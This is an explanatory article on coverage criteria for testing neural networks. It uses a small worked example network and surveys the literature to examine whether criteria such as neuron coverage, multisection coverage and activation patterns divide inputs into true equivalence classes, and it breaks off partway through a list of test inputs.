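# Coverage criteria for neural networks: equivalence classes of behaviour and what covering them shows

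## Background: testing a trained network and the argument from coverage

A coverage criterion measures how much of a neural network's possible behaviour a set of tests has reached. It defines a list of targets, such as "neuron 12 is active", and coverage is the share of them that the tests hit. Software engineers have applied similar criteria to ordinary programs since the 1960s. In 2017 researchers began to adapt them to networks that recognise images, steer cars or detect malicious files. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on the subject and noted a dip in publications in 2021, when doubts about the reliability of the criteria were growing. Those doubts persist. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried several criteria on language models and found them adequate for judging how varied a test set is, but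 weak at revealing errors.

All of these criteria rest on the argument that if a network handles every input in a group the same way, then testing one input from each group is as good as testing every input.

### The parts of a network, and a small example

A neural network is a function made of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron that outputs 0 has no influence on the neurons after it.

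A network's neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel, one or more hidden layers transform it, and the output layer gives the answer. In an image classifier, the early hidden layers tend to respond to edges and colours and the later ones to things like noses and wheels, as Pei, Cao and colleagues explain in *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that started this line of work. The networks in their experiments had between 52 and 94,059 neurons.

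A training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as "7" for a picture of a handwritten seven. Because developers don't set the weights by hand, they don't know most of the rules that the resulting program follows.

A network small enough to check with a pencil shows the parts at work. Call it the example network. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −2 and 2, so the possible inputs form a square with an area of 16. It has one hidden layer of three neurons and a score s:

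- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- s = h1 + h2 − 2·h3 − 0.5

The network gives the label A if s is above 0 and B otherwise. The correct label is A exactly when x1 + x2 is above 0.5.

For the input x1 = 1.5, x2 = 1, we get h1 = 1.5, h2 = 1 and h3 = ReLU(1.5 + 1 − 1) = 1.5. The score is 1.5 + 1 − 3 − 0.5 = −1, so the network outputs B. But x1 + x2 is 2.5, well above 0.5, so the correct output is A.

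Over the whole square, the network is wrong on 6.75 of the 16 units of area, about 42%. On 3 of those units it answers B where A is correct, as it did above. The weight of −2 on h3 causes these errors. When both inputs are positive and their sum is above 1, increasing the sum further lowers the score, and from a sum of 1.5 onwards the answer is B. On the other 3.75 units the network answers A where B is correct. For example, when the input is (1, −1), ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the score is 0.5 and the answer is A, although the inputs sum to 0. Changing the weight on h3 from −2 to 0 would correct all of the wrong B answers but none of the wrong A answers.

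No one would deploy a network this bad, but all its errors are known in advance, so we can see exactly which ones a given set of tests would miss.

### Tests, oracles, failures and faults

A test input is an input that someone runs through the network to compare the output with the correct one. The source of the correct output is called the oracle. For the example network, the oracle is a formula that compares x1 + x2 with 0.5. Real networks seldom have such a formula, since a developer who had one would have little reason to train a network. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) consider this "oracle problem" particularly severe for learned systems.

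The usual oracle is a person who labels the test inputs, which is expensive. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. To avoid labelling, they took three networks trained for the same task and looked for inputs on which the networks disagreed, since at least one of them must then be wrong. They found thousands of such inputs. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same photograph. The method cannot detect a mistake that all three networks share.

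A wrong output is a failure, and its cause is a fault. One fault can cause many failures. This distinction comes from ordinary software. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, describes how a person's mistake puts a defect (another word for a fault) into the product, which may then cause failures. Some defects cause a failure whenever the faulty code runs, some only in particular circumstances, and some never.

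A fault in a program is often a line that a programmer can point to and correct, but it is much harder to say what a fault in a network is. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) calls the notion "elusive" and estimates the number of faults by grouping misclassified images that resemble each other and counting each group as one fault. The example network has infinitely many failures, and it seems fair to say that it has two faults, the weight on h3 and the loss of negative inputs. That count is possible only because the network is tiny and the correct rule is known.

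An adversarial example is an input made by altering an ordinary one so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network's answer changes from right to wrong. Researchers have relied heavily on adversarial examples to show that a coverage criterion works. Aghababaeyan and colleagues object that such inputs are mostly unrealistic, and that a criterion that is sensitive to them may not help find the failures that natural inputs cause.

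### Why testers sort inputs into classes

The smallest images in the *DeepXplore* experiments, handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel takes one of 256 values. There are therefore 256 to the power 784 possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. Most of them are visual noise, but even the recognisable ones are far too many to run. ISTQB's basic principles of testing include that exhaustive testing is infeasible except in trivial cases, and that tests can show the presence of defects but cannot prove their absence. So a tester picks a few inputs and needs some reason to think that they represent the rest.

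Equivalence partitioning is a standard reason for testing only some of the possible inputs to ordinary software. The tester divides the inputs into groups that the program should process in the same way. According to ASTQB's *Chapter 4*, the American testing board's text on test design, the theory is that if one member of a group exposes a defect, any other member should too, so one test per group is sufficient. On this theory, a program that charges 10 for a ticket and 5 for a child under twelve needs one test with a child's age and one with an adult's, rather than a test for every age.

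Code coverage applies similar thinking to the inside of the program. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that ran during the tests. Each point where the program chooses between two ways forward has two branches, and branch coverage is the share of all branches that the tests took. Suppose the ticket program sets the price to 10, changes it to 5 if the age is below 12, then returns the price. A single test with age 8 runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%, but it takes only one of the two branches. A test with age 30 takes the other.

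Even here, full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct. If the discount should have included twelve-year-olds, the tests with ages 8 and 30 both pass, but the program is still wrong at 12. Code coverage is useful because the programmer wrote the cases down as branches, so an unvisited branch is a case nobody has tested.

### Why code coverage says little about a network

A network has hardly any such branches. In its basic form it is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that the underlying software may well contain many branching statements, but that many of these depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes in advance. Two images will therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches even when the network gives very different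 answers, and only the numbers it computes will differ.

A program for the example network needs four lines of arithmetic (with ReLU as a built-in function) and one choice between labels. The network correctly labels the input (0.5, 0.4) as A, with a score of 0.4, and the input (−1, −1) as B, with a score of −0.5. Together the two tests run every line and take both branches, so they reach 100% statement and branch coverage without finding a failure, even though the network is wrong on 42% of its inputs.

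Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of fifteen real networks, three for each of five tasks. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% for every network. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. With outputs rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same inputs covered at most about 33% of the neurons in any network, and between 0.3% and 1.5% in the three large image classifiers.

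They concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure than line coverage of how comprehensive a test set is. The experiment shows only that line coverage is useless for this purpose, because any handful of inputs brings it to 100%, and that full neuron coverage is harder to reach at this threshold. It does not show whether covering more neurons exposes more faults. High neuron coverage can also be easy to reach. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images of digits brought it close to 100%.

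### How the idea crossed over to networks

*DeepXplore* argues for neuron coverage by analogy with statement coverage in ordinary programs. A neuron, like a program statement, transforms the output of earlier ones and passes on the result. Since an unexecuted statement may hide a bug, an inactive neuron may hide one too. Pei and colleagues add that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, and they offer some evidence that the set of active neurons varies with the input's content. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, about 84 were active for each image. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, while two images of different digits had 46.

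Their illustration of a hidden bug is a classifier that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a clown for a car. Random tests would rarely find this bug, because few photographs contain a red nose. The example shows the value of unusual tests, but it is a poor argument for neuron coverage, which counts neurons one at a time. A photograph of an ordinary face would activate the "nose" neuron and one of a red car would activate the "red" neuron, so both neurons would count as covered without any test containing a clown.

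Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) made the appeal to equivalence classes explicit with DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer cars. They argue that such a car has too many combinations of inputs and outputs to explore, so a tester must partition them into equivalence classes and pick one sample from each. They use neuron coverage to define the partition, explicitly assuming that a network behaves similarly for all inputs with similar neuron coverage.

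The evidence given for letting one sample stand for its class is that changes in neuron coverage correlate with changes in the steering angle. This is relevant, but it suggests only that inputs far apart in coverage often lead to different steering. A tester needs the converse, that inputs close together in coverage lead to the same steering. This must hold with very few exceptions, because the exceptions are the crashes that the tests were supposed to find.

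Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) give the most compact statement of the whole argument in *DeepSmartFuzzer*, a paper about a tool that keeps altering test inputs in search of higher coverage. They write that a coverage criterion divides the input space into equivalence classes and counts how many contain at least one test. If the criterion "properly divides the input space", then covering every class means having a test for each different behaviour, "so that all behaviors could be tested".

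### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The criterion divides the possible inputs into classes.
2. A class counts as covered when at least one test input falls in it.
3. The network handles all the inputs in one class alike.
4. The classes include every behaviour that matters.

Therefore a test set that covers every class tests every behaviour that matters.

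The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about its premises. Premise 2 is a convention that the designer of a criterion can adopt. Premise 1 is also largely a matter of design, although not every list of targets yields a clean division. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about a particular network and the inputs it will receive, and no definition can make them true. Demir and colleagues express both with the word "properly", which they leave undefined in the passage. A tester who computes 100% coverage knows that every class contains a test, but not whether the division was proper.

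"Alike" in premise 3 can mean that the network performs the same kind of computation on two inputs, or that it gets both right or both wrong. The tester wants the second meaning. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use it when they describe the assumption behind code coverage, which is that the inputs covering the same part of the code either all trigger a failure or all do not. They argue that this assumption does not hold for networks. Most criteria, however, define their classes by the computation, because a tool can observe it without an oracle.

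The conclusion also depends on the oracle. Running an input from every class can trigger each behaviour, but somebody still has to recognise a wrong output as wrong. Demir and colleagues' phrase "could be tested" is accurate on this point.

Testers rarely rely on the full argument. According to Guo and colleagues, most of the field works on the assumption that higher coverage gives a better chance of uncovering errors. If all four premises held, this would follow, because each newly covered class would be another behaviour tested. If premise 3 or 4 fails, it might still hold as a rough statistical tendency, but only experiments can show how strong that tendency is.

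## Equivalence classes, partitions and overlapping sets

The argument from coverage starts with a criterion that divides the possible inputs into classes. In mathematics, such a division is called a partition, and it puts each input in exactly one class. Neuron coverage doesn't define a partition. It can be modified to define one, but the result has far more classes than anyone could test.

### What counts as a partition

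Take any rule that either holds or fails for each pair of inputs, such as "the network gives x and y the same label", and write x ~ y when it holds. The rule is an equivalence relation if it has three properties:

- Reflexive: x ~ x for every input x.
- Symmetric: if x ~ y, then y ~ x.
- Transitive: if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.

The class of x is the set of all inputs y for which x ~ y. If the rule is an equivalence relation, these classes form a partition, meaning that every input belongs to exactly one class. Each input belongs to at least one class because reflexivity puts it in its own. Different classes can't share an input. If z is in both the class of x and the class of y, then x ~ z and y ~ z. Symmetry gives z ~ y, and transitivity then gives x ~ y, so the two classes have the same members.

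Conversely, any partition defines an equivalence relation. If x ~ y means that x and y lie in the same set, the relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. A tester who refers to equivalence classes is therefore committed to a partition, and the easiest way to get one is to give every input exactly one label. If inputs can have several labels or none, the sets of inputs that share a label may overlap or leave some inputs out, and then they don't form a partition.

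Ammann and Offutt, in the textbook chapter *Input Space Partitioning*, give the same definition for software testers. They call the classes blocks, and require that no two blocks share a member and that the blocks together cover the whole input domain. One of their examples shows how easily a tester can break this rule. The tester classifies a program's input files as "ascending order", "descending order" or "arbitrary order", but a file with a single entry belongs in all three classes. They fix this by asking separately whether the file is in ascending order and whether it is in descending order. Each question divides the files into two blocks that don't overlap, and the answer for the one-entry file is yes to both.

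### Overlapping sets in ordinary software

Statement coverage has the same defect as the sorted files, as Hamlet and Taylor (1990) observed in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. It groups inputs by the statements they run, but one input runs many statements and so belongs to many groups. In the ticket program, every age runs the line that sets the price to 10, and only ages below 12 also run the line that changes it to 5, so the second group lies entirely inside the first.

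Hamlet and Taylor describe two ways to turn overlapping sets into a true partition. One is to intersect them, so that each combination of sets becomes its own class. The ticket program then has two classes, ages below 12 and ages from 12 up. The other is to merge all sets that overlap, which leaves the ticket program with a single class containing every age.

Merging overlapping sets always fails for statement coverage, because every input runs the program's first statement, so all inputs end up in one class. Intersecting the sets gives usable classes, but they differ in meaning from the original sets. A tester who set out to cover statements now has to cover something close to paths, the complete routes that a run can take through the program. Merging can make sense for other criteria, such as mutation testing, which plants small artificial errors in a program and groups the inputs that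 expose the same error. These groups may fall into separate clusters, and each cluster then makes a natural class.

Overlap matters because one test can represent a whole set only if the program is right on every input in the set or wrong on every input in it. Hamlet and Taylor point out that two overlapping sets can't meet this requirement independently. If every input that runs one statement fails and every input that runs another succeeds, an input that runs both would have to fail and succeed at once.

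They used "partition" only in its strict sense but kept "partition testing" for any method that subdivides the inputs, because testers had long used it that way. This looser usage was well established before anyone applied it to neural networks.

### The sets behind neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues modelled on statement coverage, has the same problem with overlaps. In the example network, a neuron counts as on when its output is above 0. Neuron h1 is on in the right half of the square and h2 in the upper half, each with an area of 8. Neuron h3 is on in a triangle with an area of 4.5 in the upper right corner. The areas add up to 20.5, but the three sets together cover only 12 of the square's 16 units because they overlap. The other 4 units, where neither input is positive, belong to no set. The sets therefore fail both of Ammann and Offutt's conditions.

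The input (0.6, 0.6) lies in all three sets. It gives h1 = 0.6, h2 = 0.6 and h3 = 0.2, so this one test brings neuron coverage to 100%. The score is 0.3 and the network correctly outputs A. A tester who stopped at full neuron coverage would therefore find no errors, even though the network is wrong on 42% of its inputs.

Switching on a common neuron isn't an equivalence relation between inputs, because it isn't transitive. The input (1, −1) switches on only h1, (0.3, 0.3) switches on h1 and h2, and (−1, 1) switches on only h2. The second input shares a neuron with each of the other two, but they share none with each other. The relation isn't reflexive either, since (−1, −1) switches on no neuron and so shares none with itself.

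In this example, testing one input also doesn't show whether the network is correct on the rest of the set. Both (0.6, 0.6) and (1, −1) switch on h1, but the network gives the right output only for the first.

Each neuron, taken alone, splits the inputs into two classes, on and off. Neuron coverage requires one test in the "on" class of each neuron's partition. It does not require a test in any "off" class or in any particular combination of classes. The criterion is clear, but its targets come from different partitions, so they are not the equivalence classes of a single partition.

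### Why "similar coverage" does not help

Tian and colleagues based DeepTest's classes on similar neuron coverage instead. Two coverage percentages count as similar if they differ by no more than some tolerance, so similarity is not transitive. In the example network, a single input can have a coverage of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If "similar" means at most 40 points apart, each value is similar to the next, but 0% is not similar to 100%. In a network with thousands of neurons, a chain of tiny differences in coverage could link an input that activates almost no neurons to one that activates nearly all of them.

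Requiring exactly equal percentages would restore transitivity, because each input has only one percentage. But these classes ignore which neurons are active. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a coverage of 33% but activate different neurons. In a network of 100 neurons, there are about 10^29 ways for half of them to be active.

DeepTest's experiments used two measures. To relate coverage to steering, Tian and colleagues used the percentage of neurons activated. Its rank correlation with the steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.78 for one driving network and about −0.1 for the other two, so in those two the percentage would hardly help to rank the angles. To find out whether blurring a photograph has a different effect from rotating it, they compared which neurons fired, using the Jaccard distance. Among the neurons that fire for at least one of two images, this is the share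 that fire for only one. The median distance ranged from 0.002 in one network to 0.67 in another.

The Jaccard distance is the better measure for defining classes, since it depends on which neurons are active, but any tolerance above zero brings back the problem with transitivity. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) instead groups images of one scenario by how many neurons of a layer are active, and reports the share of images outside the largest group and its two neighbours. The reasoning is that images with similar activation should have similar numbers of active neurons. They do, but so can images that activate different neurons.

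### Activation patterns

If the Jaccard distance between two inputs must be zero, they have to activate exactly the same neurons. This is also what Hamlet and Taylor's first repair gives for neuron coverage, once the inputs that activate nothing have a class of their own. Each input gets one label, its activation pattern, which lists the neurons that are on and those that are off. (Merging the sets instead would leave the example network with two classes, "at least one neuron on" and "none on".)

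With three neurons there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable patterns. Seven of them occur in the example network:

| h1 | h2 | h3 | Example input | Area | Score s in this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | (0.6, 0.6) | 3.5 | 1.5 − x1 − x2 |
| on | on | off | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.5 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 |
| on | off | on | (1.5, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.5 − x1 − 2·x2 |
| on | off | off | (1, −1) | 3.5 | x1 − 0.5 |
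| off | on | on | (−0.2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 − 2·x1 − x2 |
| off | on | off | (−1, 1) | 3.5 | x2 − 0.5 |
| off | off | off | (−1, −1) | 4 | −0.5 |

The eighth pattern, with h1 and h2 off and h3 on, can't occur. When h1 and h2 are off, both inputs are zero or less, but h3 is on only when the inputs sum to more than 1. A test set can therefore cover at most 87.5% of the eight patterns, unless the tester knows to exclude the impossible one from the total.

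The areas add up to 16, so no input is missing or counted twice. This depends on a convention for inputs exactly on a boundary, where a neuron's sum is 0. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, count such a neuron as off, so every input of any ReLU network has exactly one pattern.

As the last column of the table shows, all the inputs in a class go through the same linear formula, which was not true of the overlapping sets. Once we know which neurons are on, each ReLU either passes its sum along unchanged or outputs zero, so the network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs in a class are therefore alike in how the network computes their answers, but it can still be right on some of them and wrong on others.

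The network applies the same formula to every input in a class because the cut-off is 0. DeepTest instead calls a neuron active when its output, rescaled within its layer, exceeds 0.2. Intersecting the sets defined by that cut-off would still produce a partition, but the network might apply different formulas to two inputs in the same class.

### How many patterns one layer can have

In the example network, each neuron switches on or off along one of the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. These lines cut the square into pieces, and each piece is a class. One line cuts a plane into 2 pieces. A second line that isn't parallel to the first cuts both pieces in two, making 4. The third line crosses the other two at two different points, which divide it into three segments. Each segment cuts an existing piece in two, so the total is 4 + 3 = 7.

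With d inputs instead of two, each neuron of a single hidden layer switches along a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it cuts. The same reasoning gives the maximum number of pieces for n neurons:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this result from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. The number of pieces reaches the maximum only if the hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines in a plane means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. For three neurons and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Because there are only two inputs, the sum stops before the next term, C(3, 3) = 1, which would bring it to 8.

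For 100 neurons and 10 inputs, the maximum is about 1.9 × 10^13 patterns, a tiny fraction of the 1.3 × 10^30 conceivable ones. Reaching all 1.9 × 10^13 would still take more than seven months at a million tests a second, even if every test produced a new pattern.

The number of possible patterns is even larger for images. When a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^n, so the formula rules out no patterns. A single layer of 268 neurons with a 784-pixel image as input could have up to 2^268 patterns, or about 5 × 10^80.

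### Deeper networks

A neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of other neurons, so its boundary can bend wherever one of those switches. It can even come in separate pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with one input x:

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(1 − x)
- c = ReLU(4a + 2b − 3)

Neuron c is on when x is below −0.5, off between −0.5 and 0.5, and on above 0.5. It switches twice along the line, while a neuron in the first layer can switch only once. The boundaries at −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 make five classes, whereas three neurons in a single layer could make at most four.

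Adding layers can divide the input space into many more linear regions, the pieces on which a network follows one linear formula. Montúfar and colleagues think of a layer as folding the input space so that several parts of it land on top of each other. Any cut the next layer makes in the folded space then appears in every one of those parts, just as one snip through folded paper leaves several holes. They chose the weights carefully to construct networks in which the number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. With two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, their construction has at least 34,668,544 regions.

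Networks with ordinary weights have far fewer activation patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights, as before training. They found that with N neurons and d inputs, where N is much larger than d, the average number of patterns is about N^d / d!, however many layers the neurons are spread over. They proved only an upper limit on the number per unit of volume, with an unspecified constant; the formula for the total rests on a heuristic argument and experiments. For the network with three layers of 32 neurons, the formula gives 96² / 2 = 4,608, less than a seven-thousandth of what the careful construction produces. Random weights are not steep or coordinated enough to make a neuron switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which is needed to create many patterns.

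Training could change this, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of this size to memorise random points with random labels, a task that should reward extra regions. The number of regions rose as the networks memorised more, but it stayed within a small multiple of its starting value. They also counted the regions on planes through the space of images for networks that read handwritten digits, and the number again changed little during training. The evidence for trained networks is experimental, because the proof covers them only if their weights stay well behaved, which nobody has shown in general.

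Whether the number of patterns is "surprisingly few" also depends on the dimension d of the input. The estimate N^d / d! is small when d is 2, or on a two-dimensional slice of a larger input space. Over the full space of 784-pixel images, it is enormous for any network with many more neurons than pixels. For a network with fewer neurons than pixels, Hanin and Rolnick's limit is 2^N per unit of volume, which rules out almost nothing. Even a straight line through the input space can cross many patterns. Hanin and Rolnick's earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), proved that the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Their digit-reading networks with 96 neurons had roughly 96 regions along a line.

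### Counting the patterns of a given network

A coverage percentage needs a denominator, which is hard to determine for activation patterns. Serra and colleagues were the first to count the regions of trained networks exactly. They encoded each network as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every neuron and used a solver to list all the solutions. Their networks classified handwritten digits and had only 22 hidden neurons in two layers. With 11 neurons in each layer, their formula for the maximum number of regions already gives 2,449,868.

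The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette et al., 2023) calls this approach impractical for large networks. Approximate counting is about ten times faster, and counting the patterns that occur in a sample of inputs gives a lower limit on the total. A fast exact method is unlikely, because Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions is #P-hard even for a network with one hidden layer. This means no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for all such networks unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

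They also found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which can give different region counts for the same network. One of their examples has six neurons and seven activation patterns, but the function it computes has only three linear pieces, because several patterns lead to the same formula. Two inputs can therefore have different activation patterns even though the network applies the same formula to both. According to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), earlier analyses also found that many neighbouring regions in trained networks have similar formulas.

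Neuron coverage has the opposite weakness of too few targets. One of the networks in the DeepTest experiments had 13,473 neurons, and 100 photographs activated 97% of them. Adding 7,000 altered versions of those photographs activated only 72 more. Activation patterns, by contrast, would hardly ever repeat in such a test set. Even two pictures of the same digit, which shared most of their active neurons in Pei and colleagues' experiment, would usually differ in some neurons and so belong to different classes. Several research groups cited by Huchette and colleagues found that in a flexible enough network, each training example typically lies in its own linear region. On such a network, the number of patterns covered would be close to the number of tests.

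## Classes drawn from the network's internal activity

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria that lie between neuron coverage, with its few targets, and activation patterns, with far too many. Most are white-box criteria, which a tester can compute only with access to values inside the network. Guo and colleagues list more than forty just for feedforward networks, in which information flows from input to output without loops.

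### One neuron at a time

Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold on at least one test. (Under the formula printed by Pei and colleagues, the output must exceed the threshold on every test, so coverage would fall as the test set grew, but their experiments require only one.) For a given neuron, all inputs that produce an output above the threshold count as the same, however high the output is.

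Layers can produce outputs of very different sizes, so Pei and colleagues rescale them before applying the threshold. For each input, they subtract the lowest output in the layer and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The strongest neuron in a layer then scores 1 and the weakest 0, so whether a neuron counts as active depends on the other outputs in its layer. In the example network with a threshold of 0.75, h1 counts as active at (0.3, 0.3), where it outputs 0.3, but inactive at (1.5, 1.5), where it outputs 1.5 and h3 outputs 2. The input (0.6, 0.6) covers only h1 and h2, although it covered all three neurons without scaling and with a threshold of 0. With scaling, no single input can cover all three, since the weakest neuron always scores 0.

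Even with the same threshold and scaling, coverage varies widely between networks. At a threshold of 0.75, the full set of 10,000 test digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' three digit-recognition networks, while the full test set for their detectors of malicious PDF files covered every neuron.

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single threshold with a range. It runs all the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. K-multisection neuron coverage divides this range into k sections of equal width, and a section is covered when at least one test puts the neuron's output in it. A network with N neurons has k × N sections to cover. For a given neuron, two inputs are equivalent if they put its output in the same section.

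With k = 10,000 sections per neuron, a digit reader with 268 neurons has 2.68 million sections, and the 10,000 test digits covered 37.2% of them. With k = 1,000, the same images covered 68.5%. The size of the test set also limits coverage, because each test covers at most one section per neuron. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50, a large image classifier. At k = 10,000, those photographs could cover at most 50% of the sections, and they covered 22.8%.

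Outputs outside the training range fall in no section, and *DeepGauge* defines two further criteria for them. Neuron boundary coverage has two targets per neuron, an output above the training maximum and an output below the training minimum. Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the first target. Both criteria treat an output slightly above the maximum the same as one far above it.

In a ReLU network, no input can hit many of the lower targets. If a neuron output 0 for even one training example, its recorded minimum is 0, and a ReLU output can't go below that. If the training inputs for the example network all lay between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron would have a recorded range of 0 to 1. The single test (1.5, 1.5) would then hit all three upper targets, giving 100% strong activation coverage. Boundary coverage would be 50%, and no further test could raise it.

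All three criteria also depend on the training data in a way that has little to do with the network's behaviour. One odd training image can extend a neuron's range, which widens every section and moves the boundary. When Ma and colleagues moved each neuron's bounds outwards by one standard deviation of its outputs, boundary coverage of the 268-neuron network fell from 8.6% to 1.1%.

Other criteria also look at one neuron at a time but change which neurons count or when they count as covered. Guo and colleagues describe one, from the tool CriticalFuzz, that includes only neurons with high outputs on a large part of the training data. Another, from FalsifyAI, is for networks that control machines and requires a neuron to stay active for a set length of time. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that also reports how many tests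 reach a target. A coverage percentage leaves this out, since it counts a neuron the same whether one test activates it or a thousand do.

### Four tests that reach every section

In the example network, h1 and h2 range from 0 to 2 and h3 from 0 to 3. With k = 4, the sections are 0.5 wide for h1 and h2 and 0.75 wide for h3, which makes 12 targets. Four inputs hit all of them:

| Input | h1 and h2 | h3 | Section (all three neurons) | Activation pattern | Network's answer | Correct answer |
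|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 | 1st | on, on, off | B | B |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2nd | on, on, on | B | A |
| (1.3, 1.3) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3rd | on, on, on | B | A |
| (1.9, 1.9) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4th | on, on, on | B | A |

Coverage is 100%, but the tests produce only two of the seven activation patterns. They do expose the bad weight on h3, which causes all three failures. Suppose the tester corrects this weight from −2 to 0. The hidden neurons' outputs stay the same, so coverage is still 100%, and all four tests now pass. The network is still wrong on 23% of the square (3.75 of its 16 units), which the tests miss because none of them has a negative input.

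This can happen because the criterion scores each neuron separately. The sections of each neuron (h1, h2 and h3) divide the inputs into four classes, giving three separate partitions. The score adds up the classes reached in each partition but doesn't measure how they combine. Similarly, a survey could include people from every age group and every region but no old people from the north. In the example, 29 of the 64 conceivable combinations of sections can occur, and the four tests reach four of those 29.

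Adding neurons doesn't necessarily increase the number of tests needed for full coverage. If each neuron's range is divided into k sections, every test lands in one section of every neuron at once, so k well-chosen tests may be enough for a network of any size. A network with N neurons has k × N sections to cover, but k^N conceivable combinations of them.

Testing every combination of sections would not guarantee testing every activation pattern. The lowest section of h1 runs from 0 to 0.5, so it includes both inputs that leave the neuron off and inputs that turn it weakly on. To distinguish them, the tester would have to make "exactly 0" a separate section.

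### Several neurons together

*DeepGauge* also defines two criteria that compare the neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of all neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. In the example network with k = 1, h3 is the most active neuron only when both inputs are above 1, a region that takes up one unit of the square's area. Three tests can cover all three neurons. When neither input is positive, all three neurons output 0, and the definition doesn't specify which of them is most active.

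The second criterion records which k neurons have the highest outputs in each layer and counts the distinct combinations, called top-k patterns. Apart from ties, every input has exactly one top-k pattern, so these patterns do form a partition. As with activation patterns, though, there can be nearly as many classes as inputs. For the 268-neuron digit reader, the 10,000 test images produced 1,136 patterns with k = 1 and 9,684 with k = 3. For ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns even with k = 1, so testing one photograph gave the tester no information about the others. Ma and colleagues report the number of patterns rather than a percentage.

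Another way to limit the number of combinations comes from testing software with many settings. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states that most faults in such software involve only a few interacting settings. A tester can therefore try every combination of any two or three settings instead of every combination of them all. The paper's tool, DeepCT, applies this to neurons. For every group of t neurons in a layer, it lists the 2^t ways they can be on or off, counting a neuron as on if its output is above 0.

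DeepCT's dense coverage is the share of all these on/off combinations that the tests reach. Sparse coverage is stricter: it is the share of groups for which the tests reach every combination. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a layer of four neurons and t = 2. The layer has six pairs of neurons with four combinations each, or 24 in all. In their four tests, the first and third neurons always agree, and so do the second and fourth. The tests reach 20 of the 24 combinations, or 83%, but complete only four of the six pairs, or 67%. A third measure, (p, t)-completeness, is the share of groups for which the tests reach at least a fraction p of the combinations. In this example, it is 100% for p = 0.5.

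A layer of n neurons has C(n, t) × 2^t combinations. For a layer of 64 neurons, that is 8,064 with t = 2 and 333,312 with t = 3. When t equals n, the combinations are the layer's full activation patterns, so increasing t brings the criterion closer to covering those patterns. The combinations for one group of t neurons don't overlap, but each group has its own partition, as each neuron does in k-multisection coverage.

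On the example network with t = 2, DeepCT is much harder to satisfy with the four tests from the table. They reach only five of the 12 combinations and complete none of the three pairs. But four other tests reach all 12:

- (−1, −1), with all three neurons off
- (−0.2, 1.5), with h2 and h3 on
- (1.5, −0.2), with h1 and h3 on
- (0.3, 0.3), with h1 and h2 on

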